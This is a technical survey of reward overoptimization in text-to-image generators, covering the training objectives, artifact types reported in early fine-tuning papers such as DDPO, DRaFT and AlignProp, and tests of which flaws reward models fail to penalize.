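# Visual artifacts in image generators overoptimized against learned rewards

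## How image generators are tuned to a learned score

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a huge collection of captioned images, from which it learns a wide range of subjects and styles. Many of those images are ugly or badly described, and this first stage does not favor the ones people like. Many developers therefore add a second stage, reward training, which relies on a reward model. This is another neural network that takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a score meant to predict human judgment. The generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that later images score higher. The generator before reward training is called the base model.

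Reward training often improves the images at first, but if it goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the images become garish, waxy, deformed or nearly identical. This is overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking. An artifact is a visible flaw or unrequested style change that the base model did not show, or showed less.

### From noise to picture

Most generators in this literature are diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Both start from an array of random noise and clean it up over a few dozen steps. At each step, the network takes the noisy array, the prompt and the step number, and estimates the noise in the array (a flow-matching network estimates the direction from image to noise, which serves the same purpose). The sampler removes part of that noise before the next step. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*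 (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 steps with the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 40 as the default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Both generators work on a compressed form of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

It is also possible to jump ahead. If a noisy array x_t consists of the clean image scaled by α_t plus noise scaled by σ_t, then the network's noise estimate ε gives a one-step guess at the finished picture:

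x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t · ε) / α_t

The guesses start blurry and grow sharper, and researchers use them to find out when each property of the image settles. *CAST* (2026) compared the guess at every step with the prompt, using CLIP, a network that measures how well an image fits a text. The match rose steeply and then leveled off, 11% of the way through denoising for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. By then the guesses already showed the main layout.

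*Localizing Object-level Shape Variations with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) changed one word of the prompt twice during denoising. With "balls" in the first stretch, "pyramids" in the second and "fluffies" in the third, the model drew fluffy pyramids in the layout of the ball picture. So the first stretch fixed the layout, the second the shapes of the objects and the third their surface. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) likewise found that low spatial frequencies, which carry broad forms and shading, resolve early, while high frequencies, which carry fine detail, are complete only at the very end.

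Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, list color and texture among the things that late steps refine. But *Colorful-Noise* (2026) showed that the low-frequency part of the starting noise largely determines an image's color composition and structure. Both can be true if the overall palette forms early and the late steps settle only how saturated, high-contrast or shiny the color looks.

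This order matters for reward training because reward models are designed to score finished pictures. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) scored the one-step guesses along a 40-step run. Before step 15, every guess scored low. Between steps 15 and 30, some good images began to stand out, and only after step 30 could the score generally separate good from bad. An off-the-shelf reward model is therefore much more useful for judging guesses from the last quarter of the process than from the first.

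Some studies use a different kind of generator. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model. It builds an image as a sequence of codes for small patches, predicting each code from the prompt and the codes before it, much as a language model predicts words. Because Janus-Pro has no denoising steps, explanations based on early and late steps do not apply to its artifacts. An artifact that appears in both kinds of generator probably needs another explanation.

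### What the reward models measure

Most of the reward models discussed here derive from CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to produce similar vectors for an image and its matching caption. The CLIP score is the similarity of the two vectors. It measures how well the image's content matches the text, and CLIP was not trained on human preferences.

The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image from the image alone, without the prompt, so it doesn't penalize an attractive picture of the wrong subject. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP image features, fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Most of the top-rated images were artworks.

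HPS (Human Preference Score) and PickScore keep CLIP's two encoders and fine-tune them on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. PickScore's data come from users of an image-generation app. Both scores combine prompt fit and visual appeal into a single number, from which the contribution of each can't be recovered. Results for one version of HPS may not hold for another. The training data for v3, for example, also include real images and images from newer generators.

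ImageReward does the same job on a different base, BLIP, which lets image and text features interact before the score comes out. Its training shows how a ranking becomes a reward. Annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave Xu and colleagues 136,892 pairs. For a pair with better image x_i, worse image x_j and prompt T, the training loss is

−log σ( f(T, x_i) − f(T, x_j) )

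where f is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the better image pulls ahead. Only differences count, and only between images of the kind the annotators saw, so the training gives no guarantee about a picture unlike any of them. The labels are noisy too. ImageReward agreed with the human choice in 65.1% of test pairs, and two annotators agreed with each other about as often, 65.3%.

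Some rewards use an object detector to check facts about an image, such as how many objects it contains, and give no points for background, lighting or beauty. In the GenEval benchmark, which Liu and colleagues turned into a reward, a detector finds the objects and a rule converts its findings into points. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes scores 0.75 if the prompt asked for four. Hong and colleagues used another detector, Grounding DINO. Rewards for written text work similarly, by reading the lettering in the image and counting the wrong characters. Papers often call such rewards "verifiable", which slightly overstates their reliability, since the detector is itself a learned network that makes mistakes.

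The newest family is vision-language judges, which take in images and produce text. Black and colleagues had one, LLaVA, describe each image and then measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Others ask the judge a question with a fixed set of answers and use the probability of the favorable answer as the score. In practice, the score covers only what the question asks about and the judge can detect, though in principle a judge can account for anything it can describe.

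### Two ways to raise the score

Reward backpropagation trains a generator by sending gradients from the reward model back through the image into the generator's weights. The reward model is differentiable, so its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score. Xu and colleagues' ReFL denoises without tracking gradients up to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores the prediction and sends the gradient back through that one step. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, can send the gradient through the whole chain of denoising steps, but it may then explode. The variant DRaFT-K uses less compute by sending it through only the last K steps. Xu and colleagues found training on the final step alone unstable, while Clark and colleagues found it the most compute-efficient option. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) notes that the earlier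 steps get no reward guidance under DRaFT-K. They can still change, because the same network performs every step, but the gradient doesn't account for how those changes affect the layout.

Policy-gradient fine-tuning needs only the scores. In DDPO, Black and colleagues treat denoising as a chain of decisions, each a random draw from a bell curve whose center the network predicts. The algorithm generates images, scores them, and makes the draws that led to high scores more probable. The reward can be a closed box, even the size of the image file. The price is speed: on the LAION aesthetic predictor, DRaFT was more than 200 times faster. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) refines the idea by making several images for one prompt and giving each the advantage

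A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO apply GRPO to image generators. Flow-matching samplers are normally deterministic, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness at each step while preserving the overall distribution of images. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, a group whose scores barely differ produces advantages as large as a group with real differences. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that the standard version also gives every step the same advantage, whether the step set the layout or refined details such as fur.

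### The objective and its brake

Both methods can serve the same goal, which in its usual form is to maximize

J(θ) = E[ r(x, c) ] − β · KL( p_θ ‖ p_base )

Here x is an image, c its prompt, r the reward model's score, and p_θ and p_base are the distributions of images from the tuned generator and the base model. The first term is the average score, which tuning is meant to raise. The second term penalizes the tuned generator for moving away from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two generators produce the same images with the same frequencies, and it grows as the tuned one favors images that the base model rarely makes. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty at each step is the squared difference between the predictions of the tuned and base networks, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level.

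With an unlimited supply of training and a flexible enough network, the best possible generator for this objective has a simple form:

p*(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / β )

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the proof for β = 1. Training therefore reweights what the base model already produces. Suppose a garish version of a picture scores 0.05 higher than a natural one. With β = 0.05, the odds of generating the garish version rather than the natural one rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. With β = 0.01, the factor is e⁵, about 148. As β approaches zero, nearly all the weight moves to whatever scores highest, even if its lead is small, and the outputs lose variety.

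Many runs don't penalize the generator for drifting from the original model. Basic DDPO maximizes only the reward, and DRaFT makes the penalty optional. ReFL instead mixes in the generator's original training task to keep it from drifting too far.

### When a higher score stops meaning a better picture

Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward score still means a better image. Hong and colleagues use the term only when performance on the true goal gets worse. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) defines it more loosely, as a rise in scores without a matching gain in perceived quality, so a run can count as overoptimized before any image looks bad.

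An example with invented numbers shows how the reward model's score can diverge from true quality. Let s be the amount of color saturation that training has added. Suppose true quality is 5 + 2s − 0.5s², so that a little extra saturation helps and a lot hurts, and suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus a bonus of 2s.

| Added saturation s | True quality | Bonus | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
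| 0 (base model) | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 8 | 13.0 |

The score and the quality rise together up to s = 2. From there to s = 4, the score keeps rising but the quality falls back to where it started, which someone watching only the score would not notice. The reward model doesn't have to be bad for this to happen. It ranks the first three rows correctly, and its error becomes visible only because training keeps moving in the direction where the error raises the score.

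Adding a penalty of 0.5s² for distance from the base model moves the best total to s = 2, where quality peaks. That weight was a lucky choice, since the run would stop at about 3.3 with a penalty of 0.1s² and at 1 with a penalty of 1.5s². The penalty measures only distance, so it lowers the total equally for good and bad changes of the same size. Setting it well requires knowing the size of the bonus.

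In this example, the penalty also adds nothing beyond what stopping early would do, because there is only one direction to move in. Studies disagree on whether this is true of real generators. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) report in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that it largely is, because runs with and without the KL term showed similar flaws once they reached comparable scores. The Flow-GRPO results of Liu and colleagues suggest otherwise. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval reward of 0.95 both with and without the penalty, then rated the images with DeQA, an image-quality network that served as a held-out metric, meaning it played no part in the training. The base model scored 4.07, the model tuned with the penalty scored 4.01, and the model tuned without it scored 2.77.

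Those scores match but the quality differs greatly, so a well-set penalty can evidently do more than delay the decline in quality, at least for that reward. With real images, there are many ways to reach the same score, some of them close to what the base model already does. *GARDO* (2025) found it sufficient to penalize roughly the 10% of samples with the most uncertain reward, which hints at where the penalty is needed.

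### Types of artifact

Papers describe the damage in overlapping terms. Shen and colleagues asked annotators to look for images that were too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, and also mention excessive gloss and bright edges. Hong and colleagues show misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Liang and colleagues describe recurring styles and missing backgrounds, and *PAST* (2026) describes structural distortion, lost detail and uniform patterns. The table sorts these and related flaws by what a viewer can see, and one image may show several of them. Base models also have flaws, and strong classifier-free guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the prompt's influence, also oversaturates images. A fair comparison therefore uses the same prompt, starting noise and sampling settings for the tuned model and the base model.

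| Artifact type | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Color and exposure | Colors far stronger than in life, a tint over the whole picture, or bright areas burned out to white |
| Contrast and edge halos | Harsh darks and lights, with a glowing outline around figures and objects |
| Gloss and lost detail | Skin, fur or cloth that looks like polished plastic, without pores, hairs or weave |
| Drift in style | A painting, cartoon or computer rendering where the prompt called for a photograph |
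| Stripes or pixelated texture | Regular lines, grids or small blocks across surfaces that should be plain or irregular |
| Structural artifacts | Errors of shape, such as a bent racket, an extra limb or two objects fused into one |
| Ignored prompts | Objects, numbers, colors or positions from the prompt that are missing or wrong |
| Sameness | The same face, pose, palette, layout or bare backdrop across different prompts or starting noise |

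## What the first fine-tuning papers showed in their sample images

Several of these artifacts appear in the papers that introduced reward training for diffusion models in 2023 and 2024. Most of those papers aimed to show that a new method raised the score, so they tend to mention flaws in passing, in a caption, an appendix or a single sentence. Each describes what one kind of training did to one generator.

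This group includes DDPO, ReFL, DRaFT and three methods not yet described. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) combined policy-gradient fine-tuning with a KL penalty. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) presented AlignProp, which sends the reward gradient back through a random number of denoising steps, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented TDPO-R, a policy-gradient method that estimates a separate reward for each denoising step. They retrained DDPO and AlignProp for comparison.

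| Method | Base model | Learned rewards | Main training prompts | What the developers describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO (Black and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic predictor; match between prompt and LLaVA's description | 45 animal names; the same animals in three activities | Artistic drawings under the first reward, cartoons under the second |
| DPOK (Fan and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward | Mostly one prompt per model | Oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes without the KL penalty |
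| ReFL (Xu and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ImageReward | Prompts from real users | Rapid overfitting, but no particular look |
| DRaFT (Clark and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic predictor, HPS v2, PickScore, CLIP score | 45 animal names; large prompt collections | Near-identical images under the aesthetic predictor; colorful, less photographic ones under HPS v2 |
| AlignProp (Prabhudesai and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | LAION aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 | 50 animal names; 2,400 mixed prompts | One image for all prompts in an early variant; "more artistic" images in the final one |
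| TDPO-R (Zhang and colleagues) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | LAION aesthetic predictor, PickScore, HPS v2 | 45 animal names; 802 mixed prompts | Similar style, background and sunlight in images from DDPO and AlignProp |

### From photographs to paintings and cartoons

With the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward, DDPO turned a model that made naturalistic pictures of animals into one that made artistic drawings. A drawing of a wolf still satisfies a prompt such as "wolf", which specifies no style. The shift toward drawings is unsurprising, since most of the top-rated images in the predictor's training data were artworks.

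Prabhudesai and colleagues present a similar change as a strength, writing that AlignProp makes "significantly more artistic images" than DDPO. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the algorithm, because the two methods had not raised the reward by the same amount. After 100 epochs (rounds of training), the average aesthetic score on the training animals was 8.94 for AlignProp and 7.18 for DDPO, compared with 5.73 for the base model. The sample images may also come from earlier in training than these scores, because the AlignProp team reports stopping aesthetic training at the seventh epoch to keep the images faithful to their prompts.

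Clark and colleagues report that the original code for DDPO's aesthetic reward contained a bug, and that Black re-ran the experiments for them. Early DDPO curves and pictures may therefore not be comparable with later ones if different versions of the code produced them.

Black and colleagues used prompts that paired an animal with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The reward, which was based on LLaVA's descriptions of the images, was supposed to measure only whether each image matched its prompt. The images came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like or artistic, which is puzzling given what the reward was supposed to measure.

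The DDPO paper offers two possible explanations. One is that the base model learned from captioned images in which a bear washing dishes is usually an illustration, so the easiest way to draw the scene correctly is as a cartoon. The other is that LLaVA recognizes what is in a simple cartoon more easily than what is in a photograph, so cartoons earn more reward. If the first is right, there should be little drift for scenes that people often photograph, such as a dog on a beach. If the second is right, a cartoon and a photograph of the same scene should get different scores. Black and colleagues tested neither prediction.

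Clark and colleagues found that training on HPS v2 generally made images more colorful and less photorealistic. They also trained a model for longer on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor, and its images were more detailed and stylized than the base model's. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. But it sometimes produced elaborate images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. This is a clearer artifact than a painted wolf because the style contradicts the prompt.

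The HPS v2 scores also suggest a drift away from photography. In one DRaFT run, the average score rose by 0.082 on prompts for paintings but by 0.067 on prompts for photographs. A model that makes everything look somewhat painted would produce this pattern, though the gap could have other causes. The run's overall average rose from 0.270 to 0.347, while the best other generator in the comparison reached 0.279. A score so far above that of any ordinary generator means that the reward model was scoring images unlike most of those it was trained on.

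The new styles also appeared in images of subjects outside the training prompts. Black and colleagues saw the effects of aesthetic training in unlisted animals and everyday objects. In the DRaFT experiments, a model trained with HPS v2 on the 45 animals applied the same style to other subjects. Training therefore seems to have changed how the generator renders scenes in general, not just animals.

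### Oversaturated color and unnatural shapes

Fan and colleagues trained a model on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit" with ImageReward as the reward. With a KL penalty, the model scored high on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor, but without the penalty it could produce oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes.

In a separate experiment, leaving out the KL penalty did not cause visible damage right away. Black and colleagues trained one model on the four DPOK prompts, again with ImageReward and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and report high-quality images after 20,000 reward queries (each query scores one image). Each DPOK model also used 20,000 images, but all for a single prompt, which is roughly four times as many per prompt. That may explain why the rabbit fared worse, although the two teams' training settings also differed in other ways. Even in Black's run, the aesthetic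 score, a held-out metric, began to drop within 25,000 queries for "four wolves in the park".

Fan and colleagues also found that a model trained without reinforcement learning often made oversaturated images. For this supervised comparison, they had the base model make 20,000 images and then trained it to imitate them, giving more weight to those with a higher reward. A stronger penalty for departing from the base model reduced the oversaturation but also lowered the ImageReward score. Since the imitated images all came from the base model, the oversaturation can't have arisen from a cycle in which the model makes ever more extreme images and then learns from them.

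Classifier-free guidance may have contributed. The base model's images carry its effects, so a model that learns to imitate them and then samples with guidance again could apply some of those effects twice. The DPOK experiments don't test this. In the DDPO paper, repeated rounds of supervised training quickly degraded the model unless guidance was also used during training. Black and colleagues suspected that each update left the guidance setting badly calibrated. But after a single round, using guidance in training made no difference to the reward, which weakens the case for guidance as the cause in DPOK.

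Clark and colleagues also describe stronger colors, both under HPS v2 and in a model that blended HPS v2 training with PickScore training, but they don't call them a defect. Of the six papers, only DPOK reports unnatural shapes under a learned reward when describing its samples. Such shapes are also hard to attribute to reward training with these base models. Xu and colleagues list distorted, incomplete and duplicated body parts among the known faults of generators that have had no reward training.

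### One image for every prompt

In the DRaFT experiments with the aesthetic predictor, images improved at first and then became nearly identical. Clark and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to deficiencies in the reward. The aesthetic predictor makes this collapse especially easy because it scores the image without using the prompt, so the same picture can get the same high score for "cat" and for "shark".

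AlignProp reports the most extreme collapse. Sending the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. To counter this, AlignProp chooses the number of steps the gradient passes through at random for each update, from 0 to 50. Path length can't be the whole explanation, though, because DRaFT also reports images converging under the aesthetic predictor with shorter paths. A long path may speed up the collapse without being necessary for it.

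Clark and colleagues tried two ways to restore variety to DRaFT's images, and neither worked well. They first switched off random parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, so that the generator could not rely on any fixed set of features. The images still converged, even with 95% switched off at a time. They also tried adding a bonus for differences between images in the same batch. A large bonus increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

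All these reports leave open whether some training methods are more prone to sameness or have simply reached higher rewards. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AlignProp, two versions of DDPO and their own two methods, then compared images whose aesthetic scores were all within 0.1 of 7. They report that AlignProp and DDPO showed "notable saturation in terms of style, background, and sunlight", while their own methods gave more varied results. "Saturation" here seems to mean convergence rather than strong color, because the sentence contrasts it with diversity.

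This is the best-designed visual comparison in the group because the images have the same score, so differences in score can't explain how they differ. It also shows that images start to converge well before scores approach 9, which AlignProp can reach. However, every image came from the same random seed. Starting noise influences palette and layout, so a shared seed can by itself make images for different prompts look alike. This affects all the methods equally, so it doesn't explain why some methods' images looked more alike than others', but a single seed gives little idea of how large that difference usually is.

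The same paper also showed images for DPOK's four prompts, which the models had not seen in training. It reports that its methods followed the requested colors, counts, combinations and locations better than DDPO and AlignProp did, again at an aesthetic score of about 7. Prabhudesai and colleagues, also concerned about prompt-following, chose to stop aesthetic training early.

### The same animals under different rewards

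Clark and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the reward. They trained separate DRaFT models with the aesthetic predictor, HPS v2 and PickScore on the same 45 animals, then generated images from the same random seed. They made two versions of each tuned model because these reward models behave differently for photographs and paintings. The images differed considerably from one reward to another. The researchers describe the HPS v2 images as colorful and less photographic, but they don't describe a typical look for PickScore or the aesthetic predictor.

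The paper's appendix shows randomly drawn samples from models that had overfitted to HPS v2 and PickScore. Both models had lost variety and photorealism, so the loss of photorealism is not unique to HPS v2, although it is most obvious there in the side-by-side comparison. In a brief trial with the plain CLIP score, the score rose but image quality declined after many steps.

The link between reward and artifact is easier to see when the reward is simple and has a known target. The DDPO and DRaFT papers both trained generators to make images that JPEG compresses well, and both got plain backgrounds and smooth subjects. When they reversed the reward, both got dense, high-frequency texture, and with too much training the subject began to disappear. One DRaFT image showed an octopus with more than eight arms. DDPO uses only the reward's scores, while DRaFT uses its gradients, so their similar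 results suggest that the reward determines the look more than the algorithm does, at least for a reward this simple.

Black and colleagues used LLaVA to reward a generator for drawing the correct number of animals. The generator learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image showed eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas". The writing evidently affected LLaVA's reward more than the number of turtles did. Stray text can therefore be a sign of overoptimization when the reward model can read.

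### Turning the learned change down

DRaFT stores what the generator has learned in a separate set of weights, which makes it possible to adjust the strength of the training afterward. The technique is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The original weights W₀ of a layer stay fixed, and training changes only two small matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them. With a multiplier α, the layer uses

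W = W₀ + α · B · A

Clark and colleagues scaled the change from fine-tuning by a factor α, where α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the fully tuned one. Values in between gave a smooth transition, so the stylization has no sharp threshold. They don't discuss values above 1, so their results don't show whether amplifying the change would exaggerate the same artifacts or produce new ones.

"Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards" favors treating overoptimization by scaling down the weight changes from fine-tuning by a factor α. For models trained on HPS v2, lowering α preserved PickScore, a held-out metric, better than stopping earlier or adding a KL penalty. PickScore is an imperfect check because it is also a CLIP-based preference model and may share some of HPS v2's errors. The paper's samples from the model trained on a mix of three rewards were generated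 with α set to 0.75, so they show a milder effect than the training produced.

The adjustment can also apply to only part of the denoising process. In one DRaFT test, the base model handled the early steps and the tuned weights handled the rest. The tuned weights had to be active for at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps to change the image substantially, even though the gradient had passed through only the last few steps in training. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the learned change for ten steps at a time. The early steps mainly affected the image's content and the later ones its fine detail, so the learned style is not just a filter applied to a finished picture.

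### How much weight the samples can bear

The selection of sample images can make the damage from overoptimization look milder or worse than it was. For the DDPO samples, Black and colleagues looked through each method's training history and picked the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate, so their main figures leave out the worst damage by design. Developers of competing methods have an incentive to show such damage when they illustrate a rival's results.

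Two papers give different accounts of ReFL. In the ImageReward paper, Xu and colleagues report that ReFL overfits quickly unless they reduce the weight of the reward and mix in the generator's original training task. With those precautions, people preferred ReFL's images to the base model's in about 59% of comparisons on prompts from real users. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that ReFL was already overoptimized by its 14th training step. They list a learning rate of 0.001 for their experiments, 100 times the rate in the ImageReward paper. If they used it for ReFL too, the rapid failure may be due more to that setting than to the method.

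Xu's team also tested RAFT, which repeatedly generates images, keeps the ones with the highest ImageReward scores and trains on them. Its win rate against the base model on user prompts fell from 50% after one round to 31% after two and 21% after three. This is firm evidence that people liked the images less as training continued. Xu's team attributes the decline to overfitting but doesn't describe what went wrong in the images.

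The six papers are also not fully independent. They all use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, and the four teams that trained on the aesthetic predictor used the same or similar lists of animals. Zhang's team built on DDPO's public code. The papers' agreement is not due to one group's mistake, but it could reflect a quirk of early Stable Diffusion or of using bare animal names as prompts.

Convergence on similar images has the best support. DRaFT and TDPO-R both describe it when training with the aesthetic predictor, and AlignProp reports it in an early variant of its method. A shift away from photographic images also recurs, in DDPO's drawings, AlignProp's images and DRaFT's results with HPS v2. Strong color appears in DPOK and DRaFT, which used different rewards and training methods. Only DPOK reports unnatural shapes.

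Work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this list. Shen and colleagues still check for oversaturation, and Liang and colleagues still see recurring styles. The examples from Hong and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of structural artifacts than the early papers did. Shen and colleagues also check for excessive gloss and smoothness, which the early papers barely mention. The drift toward paintings and cartoons is harder to generalize to newer generators, because it depends on what the reward model scores highly and on whether the prompt names a style. Separating these two effects requires comparisons that train one generator on one reward at a time.

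## What reward models prefer when they score fixed images

Researchers can find some of a reward model's errors by scoring existing images and looking for flaws that don't lower the score, or even raise it. Since no generator is trained, the settings of a training algorithm can't affect the result. The test reveals errors that training could exploit, but it doesn't show whether training will exploit them.

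### Clean and flawed images for the same prompt

Hong and colleagues tested structural artifacts most directly. They assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair generated for the same prompt. People judged one image in each pair to be free of artifacts and the other to be flawed. A scoring model earned one point for a pair if it scored the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing if it scored the flawed image higher. Its accuracy is the average over all pairs. Guessing or giving every image the same score would yield about 50%.

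| Scoring model | What it rates | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | Image quality, without the prompt | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Beauty, without the prompt | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | Image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS (the paper cites v2) | Human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM, a vision-language judge | Fit with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
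| Grounding DINO | Objects named in the prompt | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language judge | Quality and fit with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | Presence of artifacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually be right 43% to 57% of the time. HPS and DeQA fall inside that range, so the test doesn't show that they penalize structural artifacts. MANIQA and the LAION predictor fall below it. Errors about flaws roughly cancel out over many images when a model is right half the time, but when it is right less often than that, flawed images get higher scores on balance. Training on more images then reinforces the trend.

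Flaws such as a bent racket may not themselves raise the LAION predictor's scores. The two images in a pair can also differ in color, lighting or composition, and the flawed ones may have been more vivid or elaborate. Training could favor flawed images in either case, but the remedy would differ. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to add a flaw to a picture and change nothing else.

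For the same reason, some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible. One prompt asked for a handbag to the left of a toaster. ORM, which scores only how well an image fits its prompt, gave the clean image 0.60 and the flawed one 1.0. If the flawed image did follow the prompt better, a person might have preferred it overall, and a preference model such as HPS could reasonably score it higher.

Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and each tie counts as half a point, which pulls its accuracy toward 50%. In the other 59 pairs, it scored the clean image higher 46 times, or 78%. Excluding ties, UnifiedReward also scored the clean image higher in 78% of pairs, and ORM did so in 74%. These models seldom score the flawed image higher, but they often score both images the same. That makes sense for a detector that checks whether an object is present, since a chair with a warped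 leg still counts as a chair. Under GRPO, images with equal scores get equal advantages, so a tie doesn't push the generator toward or away from the flaw.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the difference between two scores. HPS scored the flawed image higher in all four example pairs that Hong and colleagues print. The gap was 0.0015 for a wooden table and a fabric hat, but 0.062 for the handbag and toaster. For a training method that maximizes the average score, the second error matters about 40 times as much as the first. A model with 53% accuracy could therefore do considerable damage if its score gaps were larger when it was wrong than when it was right.

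ArtifactReward, the detector that Hong's team built for this task, did best. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contains artifacts, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. An automatic procedure wrote the question. It started with a simple version, collected images the model misjudged, had a language model propose better wordings, and kept those that most reliably separated clean images from flawed ones. The procedure used about 200 images of the same kind as those in the test. If the two sets overlap, 80% overstates how well the detector would do on new images. Either way, the comparison with ImageReward's 68% is uneven, because ImageReward was not designed specifically to find artifacts.

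Lee, Millon and colleagues, who developed a commercial image generator, similarly write in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that general-purpose vision-language judges often miss extra fingers, malformed limbs and distorted text. Like Hong's team, they trained a dedicated detector, and they added it to the reward.

### Lower scores for richer images

A reward model can also score good images too low. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that models built on CLIP and BLIP do this to detailed, attractive images. Training a good generator on such a model could push it toward sparse, plain images.

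To test this, they took 800 short prompts from collections of user prompts and photo captions, and used language models to write a more detailed version of each. A small model suggested details and style terms, then a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removed anything that conflicted with the original and wrote a new prompt of at most 50 words. For example, "A dog doing weights, epic oil painting" became a description of a muscular dog in a gym, with Rembrandt lighting, ornate details and a gradient background.

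Six generators then made images from both versions. The table gives the average scores, with the short prompt first and the refined prompt second.

| Generator | CLIP score | ImageReward | HPS v2 | PickScore | LAION aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 → 0.309 | 0.188 → −0.078 | 0.267 → 0.264 | 20.69 → 20.40 | 5.88 → 6.17 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.367 → 0.338 | 0.719 → 0.687 | 0.272 → 0.271 | 21.85 → 21.79 | 6.45 → 6.86 |
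| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 0.340 → 0.326 | 0.955 → 0.914 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 22.03 → 22.01 | 6.56 → 6.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.356 → 0.334 | 1.038 → 0.955 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 21.95 → 21.85 | 6.40 → 6.70 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 → 0.335 | 0.974 → 0.893 | 0.277 → 0.276 | 21.74 → 21.66 | 6.44 → 6.69 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 → 0.326 | 0.982 → 0.967 | 0.279 → 0.278 | 22.02 → 21.90 | 6.64 → 6.85 |

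The richer images scored lower for every generator on all four measures that use the prompt, and higher on the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt.

However, the drops differ greatly in size. HPS v2 fell by only 0.001 for five of the six generators, compared with a gap of 0.012 between its scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev on the short prompts. The CLIP score fell by 0.007 to 0.029, and on the short prompts it is slightly lower for FLUX.1-dev than for the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Fine-tuning CLIP on human choices apparently removes most, but not all, of the penalty for added detail.

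A lower score may also not be an error here. Someone who asks for a dog lifting weights may not want Rembrandt lighting, and a score for prompt fit should arguably drop when the picture contains things that nobody requested. Ba and colleagues treat the richer images as better, partly because the LAION predictor scores them higher. That is weak support, because the same predictor did poorly on flawed images in Hong's test.

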